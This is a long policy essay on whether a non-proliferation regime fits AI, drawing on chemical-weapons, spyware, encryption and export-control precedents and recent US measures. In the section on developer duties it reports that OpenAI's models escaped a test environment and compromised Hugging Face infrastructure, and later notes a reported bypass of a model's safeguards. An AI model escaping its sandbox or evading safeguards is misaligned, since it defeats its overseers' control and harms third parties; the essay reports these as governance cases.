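American chemical companies advised the negotiators throughout the 1980s, and several governments held trial inspections at working plants before the text was finished. This gave the industry a chance to fix impractical draft rules. Companies also wanted to distance themselves from chemical weapons after Iraq, using Western supplies, had attacked Iran and its own Kurdish population with them.

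They also had a financial reason. From 2000, the convention barred its parties from trading Schedule 2 chemicals with states outside it. When the US Senate debated ratification in 1997, the main American trade association warned that staying out could cost its members up to $600 million a year in exports.

The biotechnology industry faced different incentives. States spent six years negotiating inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. The main American pharmaceutical association had opposed routine inspections, partly because an inspector might learn a lot from a microbial strain or a production method.

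AI developers resemble drug companies in this respect, since their weights and training methods are most of what they have to sell. They also face no comparable trade penalty. Haydn Belfield's proposed chip agreement would create one by denying chips to states without certified safeguards, which would give AI companies in those states good reason to lobby for inspections.

### Industry outreach under Resolution 1540

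Resolution 1540 relies on outreach by states to industry and has no inspectors. In 2012 Germany, with the UN's disarmament office, began a series of outreach conferences in Wiesbaden that became known as the Wiesbaden Process. Companies and officials there compare internal compliance programmes, the procedures exporters use to classify products, screen customers and stop suspicious orders.

This helps companies that might break the law by accident. It could be useful for AI researchers who do not know that they are exporters, and it would cost very little. But a company can refuse to take part, and the 1540 Committee has no power to inspect it.

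### The Pall Mall Process on commercial hacking tools

The Pall Mall Process comes closer to AI because it deals with software that private companies sell. Britain and France launched it in 2024 to curb the spread and misuse of commercial hacking tools, including spyware, undisclosed software flaws and hackers for hire. UK intelligence estimates that about 100 countries have bought such tools, according to Panagiotopoulos (2026), in *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?*

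*The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025) recommends that export licences name a specific end user and a defined lawful purpose, and that officials consider the risk of internal repression. Governments should also explore ways to exclude irresponsible vendors from public contracts and make their suppliers check their own customers. SIPRI published Brockmann's *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls* (2026) to help the code's supporters apply the licensing part.

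The code is voluntary, and phrases such as "exploring opportunities" and "as appropriate" leave governments a lot of discretion. Twenty-seven countries have signed it. Panagiotopoulos notes that Israel and India, where important vendors are based, do not take part, and that the code has no mechanism for holding governments to their promises. Alexandra Paulus, a researcher at the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, thinks many governments would refuse such a mechanism because they consider the tools important to their security.

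Guidelines for companies followed on 11 November 2026. They ask businesses that develop, sell or finance hacking tools to vet customers, build in safeguards, monitor misuse, and stop sales and support when there is a credible risk of serious abuse. Martin (2026), in *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms*, reports that 14 governments, including the United States, endorsed them at a conference attended by 43 countries. The guidelines carry no penalties, but the organisers expect governments, which buy the tools and license their export, to put pressure on companies.

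Starks (2026) reports in *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* that civil society groups had wanted mandatory "kill switches" that could disable a tool remotely. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center told Starks that there is no clear way to track what countries are doing to implement the commitments. The Record reported a further complaint from the 2025 conference in Paris, that the companies taking part are not the ones whose products cause concern.

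This suggests that a voluntary AI code would mostly attract developers who were already fairly careful. Governments would also have less leverage over AI developers than over spyware companies, which sell mainly to states and can lose their business if states stop buying. A large AI developer can earn its money from companies and consumers instead.

### Duties proposed for AI developers

Nicolini, who wants to widen Resolution 1540, argues that AI regulation must include systematic cooperation with private companies. Her proposals include transparency agreements, mandatory risk assessments, reporting, export controls on high-risk models and rules for safe release. Developers would also submit model cards, which describe a model's abilities and limits, and let auditors examine their software. These proposals are sensible, but she does not specify how dangerous a model must be before a duty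 applies or what happens to a company that ignores its duties.

Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that rules can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and independently audit. Duties under a non-proliferation regime should be open to the same checks, because states that distrust each other will not accept a company's assurance as proof that a rival is complying.

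The most detailed proposals come from a company that would have to follow them. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a framework of obligations for frontier developers, who would have to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks and disclose the results. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* (2026) lists the main requirements:

- a published safety framework, and a risk report at least every six months
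- a report to the responsible agency within 15 days of a serious security incident
- at least one independent evaluator, within six months of the rules taking effect
- security standards for model weights and infrastructure
- protection for whistleblowers, and civil penalties for false statements

The agency could also block risky models. The rule on evaluators has a problem, because a company that chooses and pays its own evaluator can pick a lenient one. Anthropic would address this with a system that rates evaluators and assigns them to companies. The OPCW avoids the problem because governments pay its inspectors.

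Some of these duties already exist. California and New York require safety frameworks and reports on the capabilities and risks of frontier models, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. European law has rules on reporting incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI told the European Commission's AI Office and the public about the incident, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*.

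Anthropic's chief executive went further in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposes legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and control over the general pace of development. Under the speed limit, companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The government could block risky training, but Amodei opposes a general pause.

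Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with some. Embedded evaluators could see things that a visiting auditor would miss, such as an alarming test result left out of the published report.

Amodei would keep existing liability law, so that complying with the new rules would not protect a careless company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees but considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate".

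None of these American proposals would bind a developer in another country. They would become part of a non-proliferation regime only if the Security Council or a new treaty required every state to pass similar laws. Governments would also need to add rules on customer vetting, which the proposals cover only lightly, and could use the Pall Mall guidelines as a starting point. A developer could offer ordinary hosted access to anyone but verify a customer's identity and purpose before unlocking advanced help with virology or hacking. It could also stage the release, giving the model first to government testers, then to selected organisations that can fix the weaknesses the model finds, and only later to the public.

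### The US executive order of June 2026

The United States has set up a voluntary version of staged release. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, and the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives its text. It told agencies to design the arrangement within 60 days, with these steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using a classified test of the model's hacking abilities.
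2. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The aim is to let organisations such as operators of critical infrastructure strengthen their defences early.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public may have to wait longer. But the order does not allow officials to stop a release because of what they find, and it expressly rules out using this arrangement to create a licensing requirement. It also sets the threshold by hacking ability alone, so it would not cover a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking.

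A legal commentary on Mondaq says the 30 days replaced a planned 90-day review. It also warns that participation may be nearly compulsory in practice, because a company that refuses could attract national security scrutiny. That seems plausible, since the government used export law to restrict two Anthropic models in the same month.

Amodei wanted a stronger order. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he called for mandatory tests covering biological weapons, loss of control and automated research as well as cybersecurity.

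Mandatory testing would not be enough if the testing agency lacked the staff to finish on time. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposal to require CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a model under the proposal, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed the deadline. The institute counts roughly five frontier labs and suggests that the government could assess them itself instead of waiting for a private auditing industry to develop. Even 20 full-time inspectors at each lab would total only about 100 people.

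In September six AI companies signed a further voluntary agreement at the White House, promising internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the terms as "police yourselves". *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) reports that the White House was considering whether to make the agreement binding.

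### Commercial interests and antitrust law

Developers are a practical choice for these duties because they know their models best and control hosted access. But they make money by releasing models, and a company that delays may lose customers to one that does not. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei warns that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom".

Developers also help to write the rules. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company uses regulation for its own benefit. Anthropic's framework is aimed at frontier developers, which weakens the usual objection that large companies support expensive rules to burden small rivals. The leading companies are more likely to push for tests they already know they can pass. The chemical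 industry also shaped the Chemical Weapons Convention, but states wrote the thresholds into the treaty and international inspectors apply them.

AI developers that act together face a legal risk in the United States, where competitors generally may not agree to restrict what they sell. On 18 September 2026, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

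A company that decides alone to delay its own model makes no agreement with anyone. American courts also generally protect competitors who lobby together for a new law. A private deal to hold back a class of models carries much more antitrust risk, even if its purpose is safety. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce found that most of the antitrust experts it asked opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators. Duties in national law would largely avoid this risk, because each company would be obeying the government without needing its rivals' consent.

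### A developer that limited its own model

Developers sometimes limit a model's abilities even when the law doesn't require it. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 per cent to 81 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for the previous model.

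Moonshot filtered its data to reduce misuse, accepting that the model would fail twice as many of the test's tasks as it would have without the filter. The model still scored 48 percentage points higher than its predecessor, and would have scored 57.5 points higher without the filter. Most of the improvement in hacking evidently came from general ability or from data that Moonshot kept. The company then published the weights on 4 November, so anyone with enough hardware can try to train the missing skills back in.

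The case also shows how much an outsider can verify. Anyone can download the model and test whether it scores 81 per cent. To confirm the 90.5 per cent, an auditor would need the unfiltered version, and to confirm what Moonshot removed, the auditor would need its training data. Other duties have similar limits:

| Duty | What outsiders could check | What they would mostly have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
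| Risk assessment | The model's results when they repeat the tests | Whether the company left out worrying results from earlier versions |
| Incident reporting | Damage to other organisations, and accounts from whistleblowers | Incidents that harmed nobody outside the company |
| Security for weights | Access logs, and whether hired attackers can steal a test file | Whether a thief has already taken a copy unnoticed |
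| Customer vetting | Whether the company accepts an applicant with a false identity | What approved customers do with the answers |
| Staged release | Release dates and lists of early users | How the company uses the model internally before release |

Embedded evaluators could reduce how much outsiders have to take on trust, especially about test results and internal use. They would need permission to report to a government without the company's approval and, in an international regime, to share at least their conclusions with other states. A government that regards its leading AI company as a military asset may be as reluctant as the company to allow such sharing.

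## The case that non-proliferation is the wrong model for AI

Most of the proposals so far borrow from the regimes for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, think this is a mistake. They are responding to AI executives such as Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who have pointed to the IAEA as a guide for governing AI. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the comparison leads people to overestimate how much the spread of models can be controlled, and to focus on weapons more than on AI's economic uses.

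### Three differences from nuclear technology

**Generality.** Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and the most important geopolitical use of nuclear technology is the bomb. Almost every industry can use AI, and armed forces use it for much besides weapons. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that AI is not a weapon, though someone can build it into one. They take seriously the worry that a model could teach unskilled people to make weapons of mass destruction, but in June 2025 they were unsure whether the risk was real. They add that having more physics PhDs also makes such weapons easier to get, and governments do not regulate degrees as they regulate weapons.

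But non-proliferation regimes have long covered dual-use goods that are not weapons, such as certain fermenters that hold 20 litres or more. The United Kingdom even requires many foreign students to get security clearance before postgraduate study in sensitive sciences.

Controls on a general-purpose technology do burden more harmless users. Regulators usually limit this burden by controlling only part of the technology, such as larger fermenters. AI is harder to divide up, because the same weights may be used to draft a contract and to explain how to make a toxin. A developer can separate these abilities to some extent by filtering the training data, as Moonshot did, or by hosting the model and refusing certain requests. Governments could then require a licence only for the unrestricted version.

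Some non-proliferation scholars support this narrower approach. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, write that decisions about whether and how to release advanced models can directly affect the risks from weapons of mass destruction. A government can act on this link without treating all AI as a weapon.

**Excludability.** A resource is excludable if its owner can keep others from getting it. A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, and Horowitz and Kahn see no equivalent for AI. Chips come closest, but smugglers have taken many to China, Chinese companies may eventually learn to make the best ones, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs. Trained models are software, which companies want to sell widely.

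Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear regime as an "export cartel", which works only if its members control something nobody can get elsewhere. Export controls also encourage buyers to find substitutes, so they gain time for the country that imposes them but do not stop a technology from spreading. If open-weight models slightly behind the leaders are good enough for most companies, criminals and armies, controlling the leading models achieves even less.

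However, the contrast with uranium is overstated. Uranium ore is fairly common, and what most countries lack is the industrial ability to enrich it. Pakistan and North Korea both acquired that ability, so the suppliers' monopoly on enrichment was temporary too. The obstacle to obtaining advanced chips is also manufacturing. In *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, Kembery (2024) quotes supporters of chip controls who call computing power "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", but warns that smaller models, decentralised training and open weights could make it less so. Horowitz and Kahn's argument is much stronger against controls on weights, since nobody can exclude anyone from a published model.

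**Strategic value.** Even one old, crude nuclear weapon changes a country's position in the world. Horowitz and Kahn cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a sign of how much it matters whether a country has the bomb. AI's value, by contrast, increases gradually with its performance, as with engines or aircraft carriers. Horowitz and Kahn accept that superintelligence might change this by giving its creator a lasting lead, but they consider the idea unproven.

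Existing regimes already control technologies of this kind. The Missile Technology Control Regime applies its strictest controls to missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, although a missile with a range of 290 kilometres is also dangerous. Controls like these mostly delay rivals who are trying to acquire the technology.

The value of AI may also grow less gradually for a terrorist group than for a state. The group might still be unable to make a working pathogen after ten successive models, then solve its last technical problem with the eleventh. A delay could be worthwhile if governments used it to prepare vaccines or tighten checks on laboratory suppliers.

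### Governing AI sector by sector

Horowitz and Kahn would rather have existing institutions add rules for AI in their own fields. National and international bodies already govern most of the areas where people would use it, including consumer safety, bank lending and weapons testing. The models Horowitz and Kahn suggest are the US Food and Drug Administration, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea.

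Suppose a hospital, a bank and an air force all use the same general-purpose model. A medical regulator could check how often it misses tumours, a financial regulator could look for discrimination in its lending decisions, and military testers could measure how often it mistakes a bus for a tank. Each would know what a serious error looks like in its field, and none would have to decide whether the model was dangerous in general. Copying would matter less, because the hospital would have to meet the same standard whichever copy it used.

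This works well for organisations that want to operate legally. An airline has good reason to follow international safety standards, because other countries may otherwise refuse to let its aircraft land. But a group that downloads a model to design a pathogen will not apply to a regulator for approval. Sectoral rules could still help later, for instance by requiring DNA suppliers to screen orders, but by then the group would have its design and need only one careless supplier.

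Sectoral governance therefore deals well with accidents and poor-quality products but is weak against deliberate misuse. Horowitz and Kahn object that pursuing an "IAEA for AI" takes effort away from more practical work. That is a fair warning about a large new agency, but a government can employ both aviation inspectors and export-licensing officers, since they do different jobs.

History gives the critics some support. *The Path of Most Resistance* (Dumbacher, 2025) finds that states made treaties on aviation, chemical weapons and nuclear technology, but at best cooperated informally on information technologies such as the internet and automation. Dumbacher argues that leaders feel less urgency about information technologies because their harms are intangible and their uses ambiguous. But her list of information technologies also includes use of the radio spectrum, which is governed by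 a binding treaty, the ITU's Radio Regulations. States accepted those rules because everyone loses when radio signals interfere.

Other critics reject the comparison with weapons but do not share Horowitz and Kahn's preference for common standards. A 2026 article from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, argues that treating AI as a class of weapons is a "category error". It describes AI as an industrial competition over inputs, a view that could equally be a reason to keep chips from a rival.

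### What happened when centrifuge designs spread

Horowitz and Kahn doubt that governments can stop AI from spreading. Alexander Montgomery (2025), in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, considers how much the spread of a technology helps someone who wants a weapon, and argues that 3-D printing, AI and remote sensing "do not independently help or hinder proliferation". A state that obtains a technology still has to get it working and fit it into a weapons programme, while other states try to stop it.

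Montgomery's main example is the network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist whose sales helped prompt Resolution 1540. Khan stole centrifuge plans from Urenco, a European enrichment company, but Urenco had already abandoned the design, and the plans were incomplete and inaccurate. They also lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn on the job and struggle to write down. Pakistan took about six years to develop its centrifuge, while countries that developed simpler machines themselves took an average of two.

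Khan's customers had similar trouble, and the network's standard parts helped Western intelligence agencies track its shipments. That tracking led to the seizure of centrifuge parts on a ship bound for Libya in 2003. Knowledge of the design also helped in sabotaging Iran's enrichment programme. North Korea had more success because it chose a better design and made the parts at home, but its first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium.

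Montgomery concludes that the spread of centrifuges slowed proliferation. The comparison of six years with two is weak evidence for this, because countries that seek foreign help are often the ones least able to manage alone. Pakistan might have taken even longer without the plans. The case does show that a country with a copied design is still far from having a finished weapon.

3-D printing is a closer parallel to AI, because anyone can copy the digital file for a part. But the user still needs an advanced printer, the skill to run it and special metal powders, some of which are already under export control. An unusual order for powder could alert the authorities, and so could the heat from a hall of centrifuges, which is the same whether or not they were printed.

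AI may weaken one of the barriers Montgomery relies on, the lack of tacit knowledge. Unlike a stolen blueprint, a model can suggest why an experiment failed and what to try next, which could replace some of that knowledge. Montgomery discusses AI mainly as a way to speed up the design of parts, find secret facilities or spread disinformation. His evidence also comes from nuclear programmes, which need large plants and rare materials, whereas a biological weapon needs much less.

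Montgomery supports licences for powerful 3-D printers and better monitoring of what buyers do with exported technology. He argues that proliferation stays limited partly because governments strengthen their controls after each failure, so his findings are a reason for calm about AI but not for leaving it without controls.

### When inspections reveal too little or too much

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe offer a more general theory of why states can agree to limit some technologies but not others. They start from the fact that nearly all technology is dual-use to some degree, and ask two questions about each case.

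When outsiders can't easily tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, inspectors need closer access to detect cheating. A battleship looks nothing like a cargo ship, but a military drone may look just like a commercial one. Vaynman and Volpe use the term "integration" for how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. Inspecting a highly integrated technology can expose military and commercial secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement.

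When a technology is widespread and its military and civilian uses look alike, an inspection thorough enough to detect violations also reveals too much other information. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone" for arms control.

The theory was tested on 24 military technologies. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree a freeze on ballistic missiles, partly because military missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the 1970s military missiles sat in underground silos, so satellites could tell them apart from space rockets, and the two sides agreed limits on them without on-site inspections. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, however, failed repeatedly from 1978 onwards, because a spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also sabotage one, and by then satellites supported much of the armed forces and the economy.

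The table applies the theory to four items. It places uranium and chemicals according to Vaynman and Volpe's own assessment of nuclear and chemical technology.

| Item | Can outsiders tell military from civilian use? | How widely used is it? | What the theory predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium | Not without inspection, since the same plants serve both | Few uses | States accept intrusive inspections |
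| Chemical precursors | Often not | Few military uses, very many civilian ones | States accept inspections that protect trade secrets |
| AI chips | Large clusters are visible, but their purpose is not | Many uses of both kinds | States may let others count chips but resist checks on their work |
| Model weights | No; one file can serve both | Many uses of both kinds | Dead zone |

Countries let IAEA inspectors into their nuclear power stations because the inspectors learn very little there about other sensitive matters, such as the country's tanks. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear technology, but they did not mention any risk to secrets outside the nuclear industry.

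Chips are the hardest item to classify. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes large computing clusters as falling "uneasily between" missile silos, which satellites can see, and biotechnology, which is part of ordinary industry. A cluster may run commercial products one day and intelligence analysis the next. Inspectors who checked its work could also learn how quickly a country can bring computing power into use and how its leading laboratory trains models.

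The problem is worse for weights because the file shows little about its purpose, as with the image classifier retrained to find tanks. Inspectors would therefore probably need to see the training data and code.

Supporters of AI agreements reply that inspectors may not need to see so much. Chips could produce cryptographic records showing that a training run stayed within a limit without revealing how the run worked. *Summary* (2026), from MIRI, the institute behind the strictest of the chip proposals, describes more than 20 options for verifying limits on AI research, including automated reviews that protect private information. An article in Lawfare also describes verification as possible, though difficult.

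Daley is more cautious and warns that even a series of harmless-looking usage reports could reveal the pace of a laboratory's experiments, especially to a rival that uses AI to combine them with satellite images and hiring data. A state that fears this will release less information, and its rival will then demand more access. Better monitoring technology could make both concerns worse.

Vaynman and Volpe's data exclude components, such as microprocessors, and technologies that only improve other weapons, such as electricity. Their theory's prediction for AI is therefore an extrapolation from cases such as satellites and drones.

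The theory also concerns agreements in which states have to check on one another. Supplier groups can work without such checks, because each member polices its own exporters. Vaynman and Volpe place drones, biotechnology and cyber weapons in the dead zone, yet the supplier groups' control lists include items from all three. So the theory is a serious objection to international inspection of AI developers, but a much weaker one to control lists or to Resolution 1540.

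Vaynman and Volpe returned to AI in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, the collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). They call an "IAEA for AI" "fundamentally flawed" when applied to general-purpose models. But they disagree with part of Horowitz and Kahn's reasoning, and argue that AI's general-purpose nature does not explain enough because states have regulated other dual-use technologies.

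Their alternative is an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies, partly inspired by the NPT and the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its members would make military AI easier to recognise, for example by digitally watermarking it or running it on separate hardware, and would supply it only to countries that did the same. Horowitz co-edited the collection, and its introduction calls the cartel "a powerful and novel strategy".

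Even these critics keep part of the non-proliferation model, a small group of suppliers that sets conditions for everyone else. This cartel could reduce suspicion between governments, as long as no state expects a decisive advantage from cheating. It would do little about non-state actors, who have no reason to watermark a stolen model.

### The American order of June 2026

An American export order restricted foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from 12 to 30 June 2026. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the policy volatile and says it undercuts global safety and governance.

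The episode partly contradicts Horowitz and Kahn's claim that it is hard to exclude people from AI, because a government can restrict a closed model while only the developer holds the weights. But an 18-day restriction is not a non-proliferation regime, and it doesn't answer their question of what a government should do with the time it gains.

Horowitz and Kahn do not appear to have answered this publicly. Their Council on Foreign Relations article, *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, came out in February 2026, four months before the order. Vaynman and Volpe's chapter and Montgomery's essay are older still.

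## Whether access to digital capabilities can be denied

The American order of June 2026 cut off access to two AI models within hours, and the government lifted it 18 days later. Both sides of the argument about denial can cite this. People who want controls think delay and partial denial are worthwhile, because a few months' lead gives defenders time to fix weaknesses, and a barrier that stops most buyers is useful even if some get round it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026) takes this view of chips, and urges senators to stop "foreign bad actors" from using advanced ones through the cloud.

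Critics think controls on code burden law-abiding people and stop hardly anyone else. In *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, Cody (2026) accepts that limits on chipmaking machines have slowed China, but thinks it isn't feasible to control a model that anyone can send as a file. In *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, Sherman (2026) finds that export controls have been far less effective for digital goods than for physical ones.

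The record on denying access to digital capabilities is mixed. Whether denial works depends largely on what someone without permission would need to get the capability anyway, and this differs between the two main precedents, encryption and spyware.

### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. At the start of the 1990s, the United States listed strong encryption as a munition, and the State Department generally approved mass-market software for export only if its keys were no longer than about 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys:

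2^40 ≈ 1.1 × 10^12 keys

In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that could test about 90 billion keys a second. It could have tried every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds. A 128-bit key was, and still is, far beyond any such search.

The programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, in 1991, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal investigators spent about three years examining whether he had exported a munition without a licence, and closed the case in 1996 without bringing charges. By then MIT Press had printed PGP's source code as a book. The export rules did not stop anyone from posting a book to Europe, where volunteers later scanned the printed code of a newer version and released it as an international edition. In a separate case in 1994, the State Department decided that a cryptography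 textbook could be exported freely but a disk containing the same program listings could not, so foreigners could still get the programs by typing them in from the book.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, learned that he would need a licence, and sued in 1995. Four years later, a panel of federal appeal judges ruled two to one in his favour, holding that programmers use source code to express ideas and that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The full court then agreed to rehear the case, which cancelled the panel's ruling, and the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing.

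In 1996 President Clinton moved most commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's more lenient controls. According to Cody, it was clear by then that nobody could contain published mathematics. American software companies had also complained for years about losing sales to foreign competitors. From January 2000, companies could sell products with keys of any length to most non-government customers after a single technical review, and programmers could put source code online if they notified the government.

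Some controls survived. Wassenaar's list still covers encryption with ordinary (symmetric) keys longer than 56 bits, though with wide exemptions for consumer products. American exporters still need licences for exports to embargoed countries and for some sales to foreign governments.

Cody is right that the controls failed to keep PGP from anyone who wanted it, but they did affect people who made no special effort to get strong encryption. Netscape offered a browser with 128-bit encryption in the United States and a 40-bit version abroad, and most foreign users used the version they had. The controls therefore delayed strong encryption for ordinary people but did little against a careful spy, who is the kind of user non-proliferation is meant to stop. They also left a lasting weakness. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the short keys from the era of export controls,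 and that an attacker could trick modern browsers into using them.

Encryption is an imperfect guide to AI, however. A good programmer could write a strong encryption program from a published description and run it on a home computer. Producing the weights of a leading model takes a huge amount of computation, so a description is not enough to recreate them. Exporting the weights as a printed book would not work either, as a trillion weights at two bytes each would fill about a billion pages. A model is therefore easier to deny than encryption was while its weights are still secret, but once someone puts them online, others can simply download them.

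### Intrusion software and the spyware trade

In 2012 researchers found that governments were using commercial spyware from European companies against activists and journalists. Wassenaar's members responded in December 2013 with an entry on "intrusion software". It covered the systems that create, deliver or direct intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They left out the software itself because a victim who travelled with an infected phone would otherwise have been an exporter.

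The word "technology" caused most of the problems. Someone who finds a flaw in a product normally explains it to the manufacturer and attaches a small program that demonstrates it, and a spyware developer needs the same information. In May 2015 the US Commerce Department published a draft rule that would have required a licence for every destination except Canada. A researcher in Texas might have needed one to warn a German company about a flaw in its own product, or to discuss the flaw with a foreign colleague in the same office. Officials would by default have refused licences for products that used undisclosed flaws. Many security companies and researchers objected, and the department withdrew the draft.

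In 2017 Wassenaar's members exempted technology that people exchange to report flaws or respond to attacks, and narrowed the wording on systems that direct the spyware. The American rule of October 2021 adopted these changes and added a broad licence exception. After eight years of argument, the control depended largely on the buyer rather than the type of software. The exception does not cover many government customers in countries of concern, or any sale where the exporter has reason to know that the customer will break into systems without their owners' permission.

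The evidence of export law's effect on spyware sales is anecdotal. In 2016, Italy withdrew the general export licence of Hacking Team, a Milan spyware company, so the company had to apply separately for each sale outside the EU. The German maker of FinFisher became insolvent in 2022 while prosecutors were investigating an unlicensed sale to Turkey, and they charged four former managers the following year. These cases show that export law can seriously hurt a spyware company, but the trade has continued.

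Many sales of spyware were lawful. Israel licensed exports of Pegasus, the best-known spyware, and Greece licensed a sale of its rival Predator to Madagascar. Governments failed to refuse these sales, so they are little evidence of whether refusal would have worked. Refusal probably would have worked better than it did for encryption, because phone manufacturers keep fixing the flaws that spyware depends on. A customer therefore needs constant updates from the seller and loses the capability within months if the updates stop. Users of a hosted AI model depend even more directly on its provider.

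### The order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing software flaws.

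| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 June | The Commerce Department requires a licence for access by any foreign national; Anthropic disables both models for everyone |
| 18 June | Four members of Congress ask for the legal and factual basis |
| 23 June | A customer with staff in Canada sues the government |
| 26 June | The department exempts approved organisations that use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
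| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The government acted after researchers reported a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards, which officials considered grave and Anthropic considered minor. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an "is informed" letter, which lets the department notify a single company that it now needs a licence, without consulting the public first. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5.21 on a Friday afternoon and gave no details of the security concern.

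The order covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those working for Anthropic in the United States. It did not formally stop Americans from using the models, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. It could therefore comply immediately only by shutting out everyone.

Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter:

- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
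- A section of the export regulations lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Neither ground fits the order very well. The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the order applied equally to ordinary civilians in countries such as Portugal. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented. On the 2018 act, members of Congress asked in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026) whether the department had followed the act's procedure for identifying an emerging technology, which involves other agencies and public notice.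 They also asked whether it had tested rival models against the same standard.

Lutnick's second letter, on 26 June, let approved organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 and restored access for Anthropic's foreign staff, but left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time". Four days later the department lifted the controls on both models, in a settlement that *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls "a fragile truce". By then Anthropic had added another safeguard, which also blocks harmless programming requests more often, and had promised the government earlier access to future models for testing.

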